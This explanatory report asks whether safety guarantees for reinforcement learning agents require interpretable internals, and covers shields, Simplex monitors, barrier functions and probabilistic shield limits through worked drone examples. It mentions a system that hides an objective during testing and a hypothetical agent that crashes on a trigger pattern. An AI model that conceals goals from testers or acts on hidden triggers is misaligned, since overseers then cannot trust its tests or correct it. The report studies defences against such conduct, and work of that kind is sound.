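# Whether safety guarantees for reinforcement learning agents require interpretable internals

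## What is a safety guarantee, and what does it mean to understand an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and picks an action, then receives a number, the reward, and observes the new situation. Over many rounds it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go, and engineers have applied the method to driving, manufacturing, finance and healthcare. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, the weights, are set by training rather than by a designer. In general, nobody can tell from the weights what the agent will do, or why. The question here is which safety guarantees people can give for such an agent without understanding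 its network, and which require that understanding.

### A drone in the wind

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., 2025) explains it with a delivery drone that must carry a package past some buildings. The area is drawn as a grid in which each cell is a state, and flying one cell north, east, south or west is an action. A southwest wind is blowing, so the action alone does not determine where the drone ends up. Suppose the drone is in cell 4A, and a building to the east fills cells 5A and 5B. If the drone flies north, it reaches 4B with probability p, and with probability 1 − p the wind carries it diagonally into the building at 5B. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action,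 not on how the drone got there.

The process also includes a reward for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π assigns an action to each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rₜ is the reward at step t. For the drone, the designers might add a bonus for delivery, subtract a small amount for every step and subtract a larger amount for a crash.

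Maximising expected return does not rule out a crash. A crash only reduces the return, so the policy will risk one when the shortcut saves enough. In one of the drone demonstrations, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the agent trained with penalties alone settled on the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. An agent may also crash while it is still learning, because it has to try actions to find out what they do. Anyone who wants safety therefore has to state it separately from the reward, in a specification.

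Unlike a program that only labels photographs, a policy helps determine the situations it will meet next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy can withstand small disturbances at every step and still lead to an accident, because the errors accumulate. So it matters whether a guarantee covers one decision ("with an obstacle straight ahead, and for any sensor noise up to this size, the network never picks *forward*") or the closed loop of agent and environment ("from any of these starting points, the drone never reaches a collision").

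### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee has three parts: a property, a set of assumptions about the world, and a strength.

The vocabulary for properties comes from the study of ordinary software. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove things about programs that run several processes at once, which have too many possible orderings to test exhaustively. He separated safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety property, and "the drone eventually delivers the package" is a liveness property.

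*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes the distinction by treating one run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite opening stretch that cannot be continued into a run in P. For a delivery drone, never crashing is a safety property, because a crash happens at an identifiable moment and nothing the drone does afterwards undoes it. P is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch can be continued into a run in P. Eventually delivering the package is a liveness property, because a drone that has circled for a week may still deliver tomorrow. The paper also proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the two notions together cover anything one might specify about a run.

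"The drone delivers within 30 minutes" is a safety property, even though it sounds like a demand for something good, because any violation is complete and visible once the 30 minutes are up. A drone that never takes off satisfies "never hits a building", so a safety guarantee alone is no evidence that an agent is useful. Some liveness properties contain a safety property. For example, a drone cannot eventually deliver its package if its battery runs flat on the way, so a rule against draining the battery prevents one kind of failure. Such rules guarantee delivery only under extra assumptions about the agent, such as that it keeps trying every action still available to it.

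A safety guarantee also depends on assumptions. Any proof about the drone is about the drone in the model, with that model's grid, buildings and wind. If the map leaves out a crane, the real drone could still hit it, even though the proof is mathematically valid. The simple version of the model also assumes that the drone knows which cell it is in. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a proof that the system never enters a state marked "collision" cannot ensure that a camera has classified an object correctly. When engineers drop features such as the temperature or the drone's destination to keep the calculation manageable, they also assume that those features have no bearing on crashes.

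Safety guarantees come in three strengths. An absolute guarantee rules out the bad event altogether. To get one, the analyst assumes the wind will always produce the worst possible outcome. From 4A, flying north and flying east can both end in 5B, so 4A counts as dangerous although nothing has gone wrong yet. The analyst starts a list of dangerous cells with the buildings, then adds every cell where, whichever move the drone makes, the wind can push it into a cell already on the list. This continues until there are no more cells to add. If the drone starts outside the list and always picks a move that keeps it outside, it is safe whatever the wind does. However, this method gives a rare gust as much weight as a daily one, and if the model allows for severe enough wind, the drone may have no safe move.

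A probabilistic guarantee accepts a stated risk and calculates it from the model. Write x(s, h) for the lowest probability, over all policies, of hitting a building within h steps from state s. For the same two moves out of 4A,

x(4A, h) = min { p·x(5A, h−1) + (1−p)·x(5B, h−1), p·x(4B, h−1) + (1−p)·x(5B, h−1) }.

The left-hand term is the risk of flying east. Both cells there belong to the building, where x equals 1, so the term equals 1 and a crash is certain. The right-hand term is the risk of flying north, which is at least 1 − p. With p = 0.95, even the better of these moves carries a risk of at least 5%. The statement must also include the number of steps h, because risk accumulates. A drone that took an independent 5% risk twenty times would crash with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%, and with no limit on the repetitions it would almost certainly crash.

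A statistical guarantee does not require transition probabilities. Testers fly the drone many times, count the crashes, and conclude with some chosen confidence that the crash rate is below some figure, provided that later flights take place under the same conditions. This involves two probabilities, the crash rate and the chance that an unlucky sample misled the testers. People often confuse these with the probability calculated from a model, but the two kinds of guarantee fail for different reasons. A model-based bound is invalid if the wind table is wrong, whereas a statistical bound stops applying if the weather changes after the tests. Marzari and colleagues add that trials alone cannot rule out a failure that occurs only under rare conditions.

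### Watching an agent, reading it and understanding it

None of these definitions mentions the agent's internals. This report divides knowledge of the internals into three levels: black-box access, white-box access and interpretability. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers that the network computes on a given input), the gradients (how the output would shift if some number changed slightly) and the ability to train the network further. Between the two, the paper places a range of "grey-box" arrangements, such as seeing the probabilities behind an output. It separately defines "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and documentation, which provides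 information about how the system was developed. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the levels from black to white are cumulative, so anyone with the weights can also run black-box tests.

Interpretability, as distinct from access, means that a person can follow and check an account of how the agent gets from its observations to its actions. For the drone, black-box access would let an engineer run the policy in a simulator and vary the wind. White-box access would give the engineer the network's file. Interpretability would let the engineer correctly explain that the drone turns back whenever the gap ahead is narrower than some width and identify where the network computes that width.

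Each level can be present without the next. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models can often only ask questions and read replies. Even the people who built a system usually have white-box access without interpretability. Anthropic holds all the weights of its Claude language models, but it admits in the introduction to its research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Full understanding has also become less of a priority. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical aims. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,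 described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A drone controller is far smaller than a language model, but having its weights is still not enough to explain how it works.

A network's weights can be useful even if no one understands them. A computer program can calculate with them, follow gradients towards inputs that cause failures, or try to prove a bound on the outputs, without anyone knowing what the network is doing. "Readable" can therefore mean readable by a machine or by a human, and in many disputes about interpretable agents, people switch between the two meanings.

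Decision trees best show the difference between following one decision and understanding a whole policy. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests ("is the obstacle less than 5 metres away?") that ends in an action, and people often cite it as the standard example of a readable policy. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton proposed a strict standard, that a model is transparent if a person can contemplate all of it at once. A large tree can fail this standard. If it asks twenty questions on every path, it can have over a million endpoints (2²⁰), so a person can trace any one decision in twenty steps and still have no grasp of the policy. Lipton therefore separated the size of a model from the work needed to compute one output, and concluded that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026)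 similarly calls a model "simulatable" if a human can reasonably inspect all of it and calculate its output, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees for that reason.

Researchers who build tree policies have run into the same limit. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) criticize some earlier methods for returning policies with too many rules for anyone to interpret, although every rule was visible. They also cite a result by Barceló and colleagues that certain questions about why a model reached a decision can be answered efficiently for decision trees of any size, while no efficient algorithm is known for multi-layer networks. An enormous tree can therefore help a proof-checking program even when its owner cannot interpret it.

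*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for this gap. It studies a shield, a component separate from the agent's policy that blocks unsafe actions, for a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The shield had 232,216 entries as a lookup table, and the same rules fitted into a single decision tree of 555 nodes. A top-level tree of 57 nodes sorted situations by risk, and further trees, averaging about 45 nodes, showed which actions were allowed in a given kind of situation. The trees reproduce the shield's classifications exactly, so the car is equally safe with the table or the trees, and only a reader's chance of following the reasons changes. The size of that change is uncertain, because the researchers measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a study with human readers for later.

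### Why people disagree

One side of the dispute holds that nobody can guarantee the safety of an agent that nobody understands. Its sharpest argument, made in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), is that test records cannot show that a system has no hidden objective, because a system that hides one during testing produces the same record as a system that never had one. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that there are far too many possible inputs to try, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss the rare input that causes a failure. Lindsey worries that as language models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it out, a monitor that reads only what they write may catch less.

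Others argue from engineering practice that a guarantee does not require understanding an agent's internals. A fuse limits the current through an appliance, and the person who fits it need not know how the appliance works. Shields apply the same idea to agents. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also defends testing from outside, arguing that black-box audits work for any system regardless of its inner workings and that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, which cannot be assumed of an explanation. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote the remark, call it unsubstantiated. The two sides do agree on some points. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural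 evidence is often adequate for narrower claims, such as a limit on demographic bias or robustness to a specified disturbance, and they do not think reverse-engineering is mature enough to settle the harder ones. Much of the disagreement depends on which property is being guaranteed, because outside observers can see a collision but not a hidden objective.

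## Can a filter on the agent's actions guarantee safety without looking inside?

A filter can guarantee that an agent nobody understands will never cause a given observable event, such as a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to do this for learning agents. Before training starts, engineers compute which actions could lead to an accident, whether immediately or several steps later. A shield then withholds those actions during training and afterwards. In one of the paper's examples, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the shield must keep the car out of every situation in which braking would come too late.

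### Solving the game by hand

The list of dangerous cells described earlier comes from a game in which the drone picks a move, the wind picks one of the possible results, and the wind wins if the drone ever hits a building. Write Post(s, a) for the set of cells where the drone might end up after making move a in cell s, and U for the set of unsafe cells. The list starts as D₀ = U, and each round extends it:

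Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every move a, Post(s, a) contains a cell of Dᵢ }

The cells that are not on the finished list form the winning region W. The shield permits move a in cell s only if every cell in Post(s, a) is in W.

The delivery drone example in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is small enough to work through on paper. In its simplest fragment, the drone can fly only north or east, and a southwest wind may turn either move into a move northeast. Suppose a building fills column 5 from 5A to 5D and the air around it is clear.

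| Round | Cells added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4A, 4B, 4C | From 4A, both moves can end in 5B. From 4B, both can end in 5C, and from 4C, both can end in 5D. |
| 2 | 3A, 3B | From 3A, both moves can end in 4B. From 3B, both can end in 4C. |
| 3 | 2A | Both moves can end in 3B. |
| 4 | none | From 1A, north ends in 1B or 2B, and neither is on the list. |

Cell 4D stays off the list, although it touches the building, because north leads to 4E or 5E. Cell 2A is on the list, although it is three columns away, because the wind can carry a drone that keeps flying north from 2A to 3B, then 4C, then into the building at 5D. The finished shield allows only north in 1A, since east might end in 2A, and allows both moves in 1B. Giving the drone more moves, such as turning back, can shorten the list but not lengthen it, because a cell needs just one safe move to stay off it. The computing time grows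 linearly with the size of the model's graph.

The same method handles rules that involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre hot water tank whose valve must keep its setting for three seconds after each switch. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. Their shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. To save energy, the agent has to learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, which nobody knows exactly, but the shield works without that information.

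### Why the proof covers every policy

A drone that starts in W never crashes. Every cell in W has at least one permitted move, since otherwise a round would have added it to the list. Every permitted move from a cell in W ends in W, whatever the wind does. So the drone is still in W after every step, and W contains no buildings.

This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the permitted moves, so it holds for a trained network, an untrained one with random weights, and a policy designed to crash the drone. It also removes, for this one property, the objection that testers can miss a rare input that causes a failure. If an agent flies a million good test flights and then tries to hit a building when it sees a certain pattern on a roof, the shield still blocks that move. Alshiekh and colleagues prove the general version for every sequence of events that the environment, the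 shield and the learner can produce together.

They also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to, given the model. For each blocked action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, in which that action carries a nonzero probability of a later violation whatever the agent does next. For example, moving east from 1A may well turn out fine, but the shield blocks it because it can put the drone in 2A, where safety depends on the wind.

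### Before or after the agent's choice

A pre-shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must accept such a list, and several common algorithms have versions that do. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe, so it can be added to any existing policy. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) let the user choose the replacement, which might be a fixed action such as braking, or the permitted action that the agent rates highest.

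Post-shields complicate learning. If the agent chooses east but the shield substitutes north and the drone collects a reward, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the agent for its original choice or crediting that choice with the reward. Neither option ensures that the trained policy is safe by itself, so the guarantee holds only if the shield stays on after training. An agent whose shield is removed to save computing time may never have learned to avoid buildings.

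In experiments, shields have often helped agents learn. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* first demonstrated this in a grid with a second drone, which was assumed to be trying to collide with the first. Over five runs, the shielded agent never violated the safety rule, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. In a comparable grid with a patrolling adversary, Pranger and Könighofer's unshielded agent never learned to get away, and the number of times it was caught kept rising throughout training. Assuming the worst case can lower reward when the danger comes from chance rather than an adversary. In the windy grid in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a shield that tolerated no risk sent the drone the long way round the building and lowered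 its final reward, while shields that tolerated a small risk allowed a shorter route.

These are small environments built for the purpose. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) tested shielding on existing games. It defined 42 safety properties for 31 Atari games, such as "duck avoids cars" in *Freeway*, and checked six of the best agents then available. All six violated 24 of the properties, including many that need no foresight. The researchers had no model of the games, so their shield used the game emulator to try every sequence of moves up to a fixed number of steps ahead. With the shield, every agent satisfied the shallow properties, which need little foresight, but only some of the difficult ones were repaired. An agent can still enter a state where a violation is unavoidable if that violation lies beyond the search limit. The backward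 calculation has no such limit, but it requires a model of the whole game.

### Filters for continuous motion

Real drones move continuously rather than from cell to cell, and control engineers have filters for continuous motion based on the same reasoning. The oldest is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha (2001). *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. Engineers first used the architecture to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines.

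The monitor has to switch while the backup can still rescue the system. Suppose a drone's backup controller is "brake and hover", and engineers have verified that it works from every state in a set R. The monitor lets the untrusted controller act as long as the drone will still be in R at the next check, and otherwise switches to the backup. As with a shield, the proof concerns the backup and the monitor. Phan and colleagues put a neural network in the untrusted role, according to *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026), and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) cites later versions that require no assumptions about the controllers' internal architecture. Relying on one backup makes a Simplex monitor more cautious than a full shield. If braking would fail but a sharp turn would succeed, a full shield permits the turn, whereas a Simplex monitor would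 already have switched to the backup.

A control barrier function avoids abrupt switching by tightening the limits on the agent as danger gets closer. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive exactly on the set of states they want to stay in. Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control. The filter allows only controls that satisfy the barrier inequality

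∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary h is large, and the inequality lets it fall quickly. At the boundary the right side is zero, so h cannot fall any further and the system stays in the set. If the agent asks for a control that breaks the inequality, the filter substitutes the nearest control that satisfies it.

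Suppose a drone must stay at least 1 metre from a wall d metres ahead, and the agent controls the drone's speed v towards the wall. Then h = d − 1, and h changes at the rate −v. With α(h) = 0.5h, the inequality becomes v ≤ 0.5(d − 1). The drone may fly at up to 5 metres per second when it is 11 metres away and up to 1 metre per second when it is 3 metres away, and it must stop at 1 metre. If the agent selects 4 metres per second at a distance of 3 metres, the filter reduces the speed to 1 metre per second.

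That example assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres to stop from a speed of 4 metres per second, and a better choice is h = d − 1 − v²/4, which subtracts the braking distance. Finding a valid h is therefore the hard part, and it requires knowledge of the machine. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) points out that most barrier methods need to know some or all of the dynamics in advance. Most also assume that the control enters the equation of motion in the simple way shown above.

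### What a monitor can enforce

Fred Schneider had earlier defined safety and liveness properties with Bowen Alpern. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), he considered a run-time monitor that watches a single run of a program and can halt it before a forbidden step. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. It must decide from the run so far, so when it halts a run, it rejects every possible continuation. The rules it enforces therefore fit the definition of a safety property.

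This result excludes liveness rules, such as a requirement that the drone eventually deliver its parcel, and rules that compare different runs. An example of the second kind is a rule that nobody watching the drone's route can work out which customer ordered medicine. Whether a flight breaks this rule depends on how the drone would have flown with a different parcel, so a monitor that observes only one flight can't detect a violation and halt the drone.

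A shield that can substitute actions is more powerful than a monitor that can only halt the agent. For example, it could enforce delivery by flying a delivery drone to its destination. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the difficulty is knowing when the shield should step in, since at any given moment the agent might still have delivered without help. A monitor also can't enforce every safety property. It has to detect a forbidden step before it happens, and halting has to be harmless, which is usually the case for a computer program but often not for a drone in the air.

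### What the guarantee costs

With a shield, engineers don't have to interpret the agent's network, but someone has to understand the environment model and the safety specification. This is usually worthwhile, because both are much smaller than the network and are written in a language meant for people to read. The guarantee still depends on four things being right.

The first is the environment model, which can be coarse and needs no probabilities but must allow for everything the real world might do. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, if the water tank ever behaves in a way the model rules out, the calculation counts the game as already won, and the shield permits every action from then on. This is logically correct, but it means protection can vanish just when something unexpected happens.

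The shield also needs the agent's current state. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, a user-written function converts the agent's observations into a state of the model, and a mistake in that function makes the shield use the wrong row of its table. When sensors reveal only part of the state, computing the best policy is very hard or even impossible in general. Engineers can still build a shield that permits only actions that are safe in every state the drone might be in, but it will block more actions.

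A shield prevents only the dangers listed in its specification, so one built to keep a drone away from buildings won't stop it from hitting a kite. Giacobbe and colleagues had to write a separate labelling function for each of their 42 properties, and far less can go wrong in the games they studied than on a street.

Finally, a safe action must always be available. A drone that starts in 2A has no guaranteed way out with any shield. Pranger and Könighofer's shield then picks the least risky action, which is sensible but carries no guarantee. Designers often base their proofs on a manoeuvre that keeps the system safe, such as braking to a stop and staying there for many robots, or circling for an aircraft.

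The size of the model also limits shielding. The best methods can handle models with billions of states, but the calculation in Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They also say that building the model takes considerable expertise, and suggest that this is one reason shielding has had few applications despite being well studied.

### When the model is learned

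In most applications of reinforcement learning, nobody has a complete model of the environment, which is why the agent learns by trial and error. Much of the work published in 2026 tries to build the shield from data.

Data alone cannot support an absolute guarantee. Suppose the drone flies north from some cell 1,000 times and the wind never pushes it aside. A standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of being pushed still runs from zero to about 0.37%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that no number of such flights can prove that a transition is impossible, so its method requires either a map of which transitions can happen or a minimum probability for any transition that exists.

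With one of these, they keep a weaker guarantee. They compute an interval for every transition probability and let the opponent in the game choose the worst values inside the intervals. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, which holds with a confidence set in advance, the proof again covers every policy that the shield allows, and the risk of a violation stays below the chosen limit.

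They tested this on variants of three small environments at 95% confidence, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. When a shield could meet it, the shield was cautious and the agent earned less reward. With a shield that used only the most likely value of each probability, the agent often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety figure came from only 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is much stronger evidence for the robust shields than the measurements.

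Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) show in *RECREG* how the guarantee weakens as the system has less knowledge of its environment. Their system trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and hands control to it when the main agent proposes something too risky. They call their central proof "policy-agnostic" because it holds for any main agent. If the transition probabilities are known, the limit on risk holds from the first step of training. If the system estimates them by counting, the limit holds with high probability once the agent has visited every state-action pair often enough, and halving the permitted error quadruples the number of visits. Those visits include the dangerous actions, so the guarantee cannot cover the flights that collect the data unless they are simulated. A third version learns the risk directly without a model, and its proof shows only that the system becomes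 safe in the limit of endless training. For large problems, where neural networks replace the tables, safety depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which the method does not ensure.

When an agent collects its own data, a cautious early shield can also block harmless actions merely because nobody has tried them, so the agent never collects the data that would show they are safe. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not, and they recompute the shield as the agent explores. To let the agent try blocked actions, they have it take a random action without the shield 5% of the time, and so accept some violations during training.

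The final policies were often far safer than unshielded ones. In a task where the agent flies close to a gravity well, the unshielded policy crashed in 99.2% of episodes and the standard adaptive version in about 4%. But in an aircraft task, the cautious shields were not always safer. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept the agent on it because it looked safe compared with unexplored routes. The paper compares three ways of estimating probabilities. Only one gives a guarantee from a finite amount of data, and the standard version uses a different one.

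Other methods replace the model with a learned judgement of which actions are dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to tell safe actions from unsafe ones and reports about 50% fewer violations during training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely, and also reports considerably safer training. These reductions in risk are useful, but they are measured rather than guaranteed. This kind of shield is itself a trained network, so we still have to ask whether anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a network they do not understand.

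Selim and colleagues show that a safety guarantee can hold without a full model of the robot if engineers know a few facts about it. Their filter treats the robot's dynamics as a black box and uses recorded data to compute a region that is certain to contain every position the robot could reach under the current plan. If that region touches an obstacle, the filter adjusts the plan, and if no adjustment works, the robot brakes. To make the region large enough, the engineers need an upper bound on how sharply the robot's motion can change with its state, and a bound on the noise. They also assume that the robot detects every obstacle accurately and can always stop. Under those assumptions, the filter works from the start of training, when the agent's weights are still random.

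## What does such a filter lose by not knowing the agent's policy?

A shield that rules out an event makes every policy safe and doesn't interfere with policies that were already safe. But many specifications have to allow a small risk, and Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that any shield for such a specification either lets some policies exceed the permitted risk or interferes with some that were already within that limit.

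### Two sides of a hill

The proof uses a very small example. Suppose that after take-off the wind carries a drone to the east or west side of a hill, with probability one half each. On each side the drone can take a clear route or a route that always ends in a crash. The specification permits a crash probability of at most 0.5, which is absurdly high but keeps the arithmetic simple. There are four ways to behave:

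| Route if east | Route if west | Crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0 | yes |
| fatal | clear | 0.5 | yes |
| clear | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow the fatal route in the east, because a safe policy takes it there. It must allow the fatal route in the west for the same reason. But then it can't stop a policy that always takes the fatal route and so crashes the drone on every flight.

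To block only that policy, the shield would need information about what the drone would have done on the other side of the hill. Each flight visits only one side, so the shield can't get that information. Recording the whole flight doesn't help, because two policies that differ only in the west produce identical flights in the east. The limit on risk applies to all the flights a policy might make, but the shield observes only the current one.

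The problem disappears when the limit is zero. One fatal choice on either side is then enough to break the specification, so the shield can evaluate each choice separately. Heck and colleagues construct an example like this one for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. With a 5% limit, for instance, the wind might carry the drone to the hill on only one flight in ten.

As long as some policy meets the limit, a safe shield exists, such as one that permits only the least risky actions. A shield can therefore keep the agent safe without knowing its policy, but the agent loses some freedom.

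### Why threshold shields guarantee nothing overall

Probabilistic shields usually judge each action separately anyway. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an action counts as safe if the lowest risk achievable over the next h steps after taking it is at most a threshold ε.

In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a drone makes a flight in three legs. The last leg has an unavoidable 10% risk of a crash. On each of the first two legs, the drone can take a long route with no risk or a shortcut with a 10% risk. The limit on crash risk for the whole flight is 20%. One shortcut brings the total risk to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, which is acceptable, but two bring it to 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

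With ε = 20%, a threshold shield allows both shortcuts. On the first leg, it calculates a 19% risk for a drone that takes the shortcut and is careful afterwards. On the second leg, it gets 19% again because it doesn't count the risk the drone has already run. If there were twenty legs with shortcuts before the last one, the shield would allow every shortcut, and the total risk would be about 89%.

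*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shielded policy may take the risky action at every step and so miss the specification. It uses this design because the alternative is hard to compute and blocks actions because of dangers the drone has already survived. Ignoring past dangers is reasonable for a single drone in mid-flight, but an operator who has promised at most 200 crashes in a thousand flights should expect 271. Brorholt and colleagues also ignore past risk in their adaptive shield, to keep the computation tractable.

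Another common version uses a relative threshold, such as allowing any action with at most twice the lowest achievable risk. It also allows both shortcuts, since 19% is less than twice 10%. It can also be far too strict. If some route carries no risk, twice the lowest risk is zero, so the shield blocks every action that adds any risk. Heck and colleagues prove that for any such multiple and any limit, there is an environment where the shield allows a choice that puts the risk over the limit however cautiously the agent acts afterwards, and another where it blocks a choice although no policy could exceed the limit.

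### Keeping a running total

The obvious fix is to track the risk the agent has taken so far. Heck and colleagues define two shields that do this, but they differ in what they assume about the situations the agent did not encounter.

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible there. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that choice:

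incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(reaching choice k) × (lowest achievable risk after choice k − lowest achievable risk before it)

In the three-leg flight, the lowest achievable risk is 10%, and the shield can allow up to 10 percentage points more. The first shortcut adds 9 points (19 − 10), so the shield allows it. The second would add another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, for a total of 17.1, so the shield blocks it and the flight's risk stays at 19%.

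The pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible. The most dangerous policy crashes 27.1% of the time, so the agent must lower that worst case by 7.1 percentage points before the shield lets it take a risk. The shield therefore blocks the first shortcut. Taking the long route instead lowers the worst case by 8.1 points, to 19%, so the shield allows the second shortcut.

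Both shields keep this flight within its limit, but neither handles the hill well. The optimistic shield allows the fatal route on both sides, because each side alone contributes only 0.5, while the pessimistic shield allows it on neither. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it ensures only that the choices so far could have come from some safe policy. The pessimistic shield makes every policy safe, but it may interfere whenever the choices so far could have come from an unsafe one.

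A safe shield is saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the hill, one saturated shield permits the fatal route only in the east, and another permits it only in the west. Others let the drone take the fatal route with probability up to p in the east and up to 1 − p in the west. All of them are safe, and someone has to choose one without knowing which policy the agent will follow.

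Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes a saturated shield directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of choices an agent wanted to make, adding each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice added early can use up permitted risk and leave too little for a useful one later. They can also build the shield while the agent operates, provided they update it only between episodes. If the shield changed during a flight, it could permit the fatal route in the east on a flight that went east and in the west on a flight that went west, which is the failure it was meant to prevent.

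They tested these shields on a small corridor, a power-management problem and two drone delivery tasks. These are the results for an agent trained only for reward in the two drone tasks, with a 20% limit on crashes:

| Shield | Smaller task: crash risk | Smaller task: choices allowed | Larger task: crash risk | Larger task: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
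| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| Threshold | 24% | 100% | 14% | 92% |
| Optimistic | 24% | 100% | 59% | 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 21% | 0% | 16% |
| Built during operation | 16% | 54% | 20% | 73% |
| Built from a log | 20% | 66% | 20% | 74% |

The pessimistic shield was no less restrictive than an absolute one, and the optimistic shield was no better than the threshold shield. The constructed shields were much more useful, since they stayed within the risk limit and allowed three to five times as many choices as the absolute shield. In the larger task, the threshold shield allowed even more choices and also stayed within the limit, but only by luck. When the agent in that task picked its actions at random under a 5% limit, the same kind of shield let the risk reach 10%.

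Each log held a million steps by the same agent that the shield was later applied to, so the shield allocated the permitted risk to the choices that agent tended to make. In effect, the log gave the shield partial knowledge of the policy. The guarantee doesn't depend on the log and would hold for a different agent, though the shield might block more of that agent's choices. All of this assumes a fully known environment model, and the largest had about 87,000 states.

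### What the shield would need to know

At the hill, the only missing fact is which route this policy takes on the other side. Anyone who can run the policy can find this out by giving it the observation it would receive there.

The same approach works for a whole environment. Start with the initial state, ask the policy for its action, and use the environment model to list the possible next states and their probabilities. Repeat this for every new state until no more appear. Since the policy has now made all the choices, only chance remains, and the closed loop is a Markov chain. The probability x(s) of reaching an unsafe state from s then satisfies

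x(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · x(s′),

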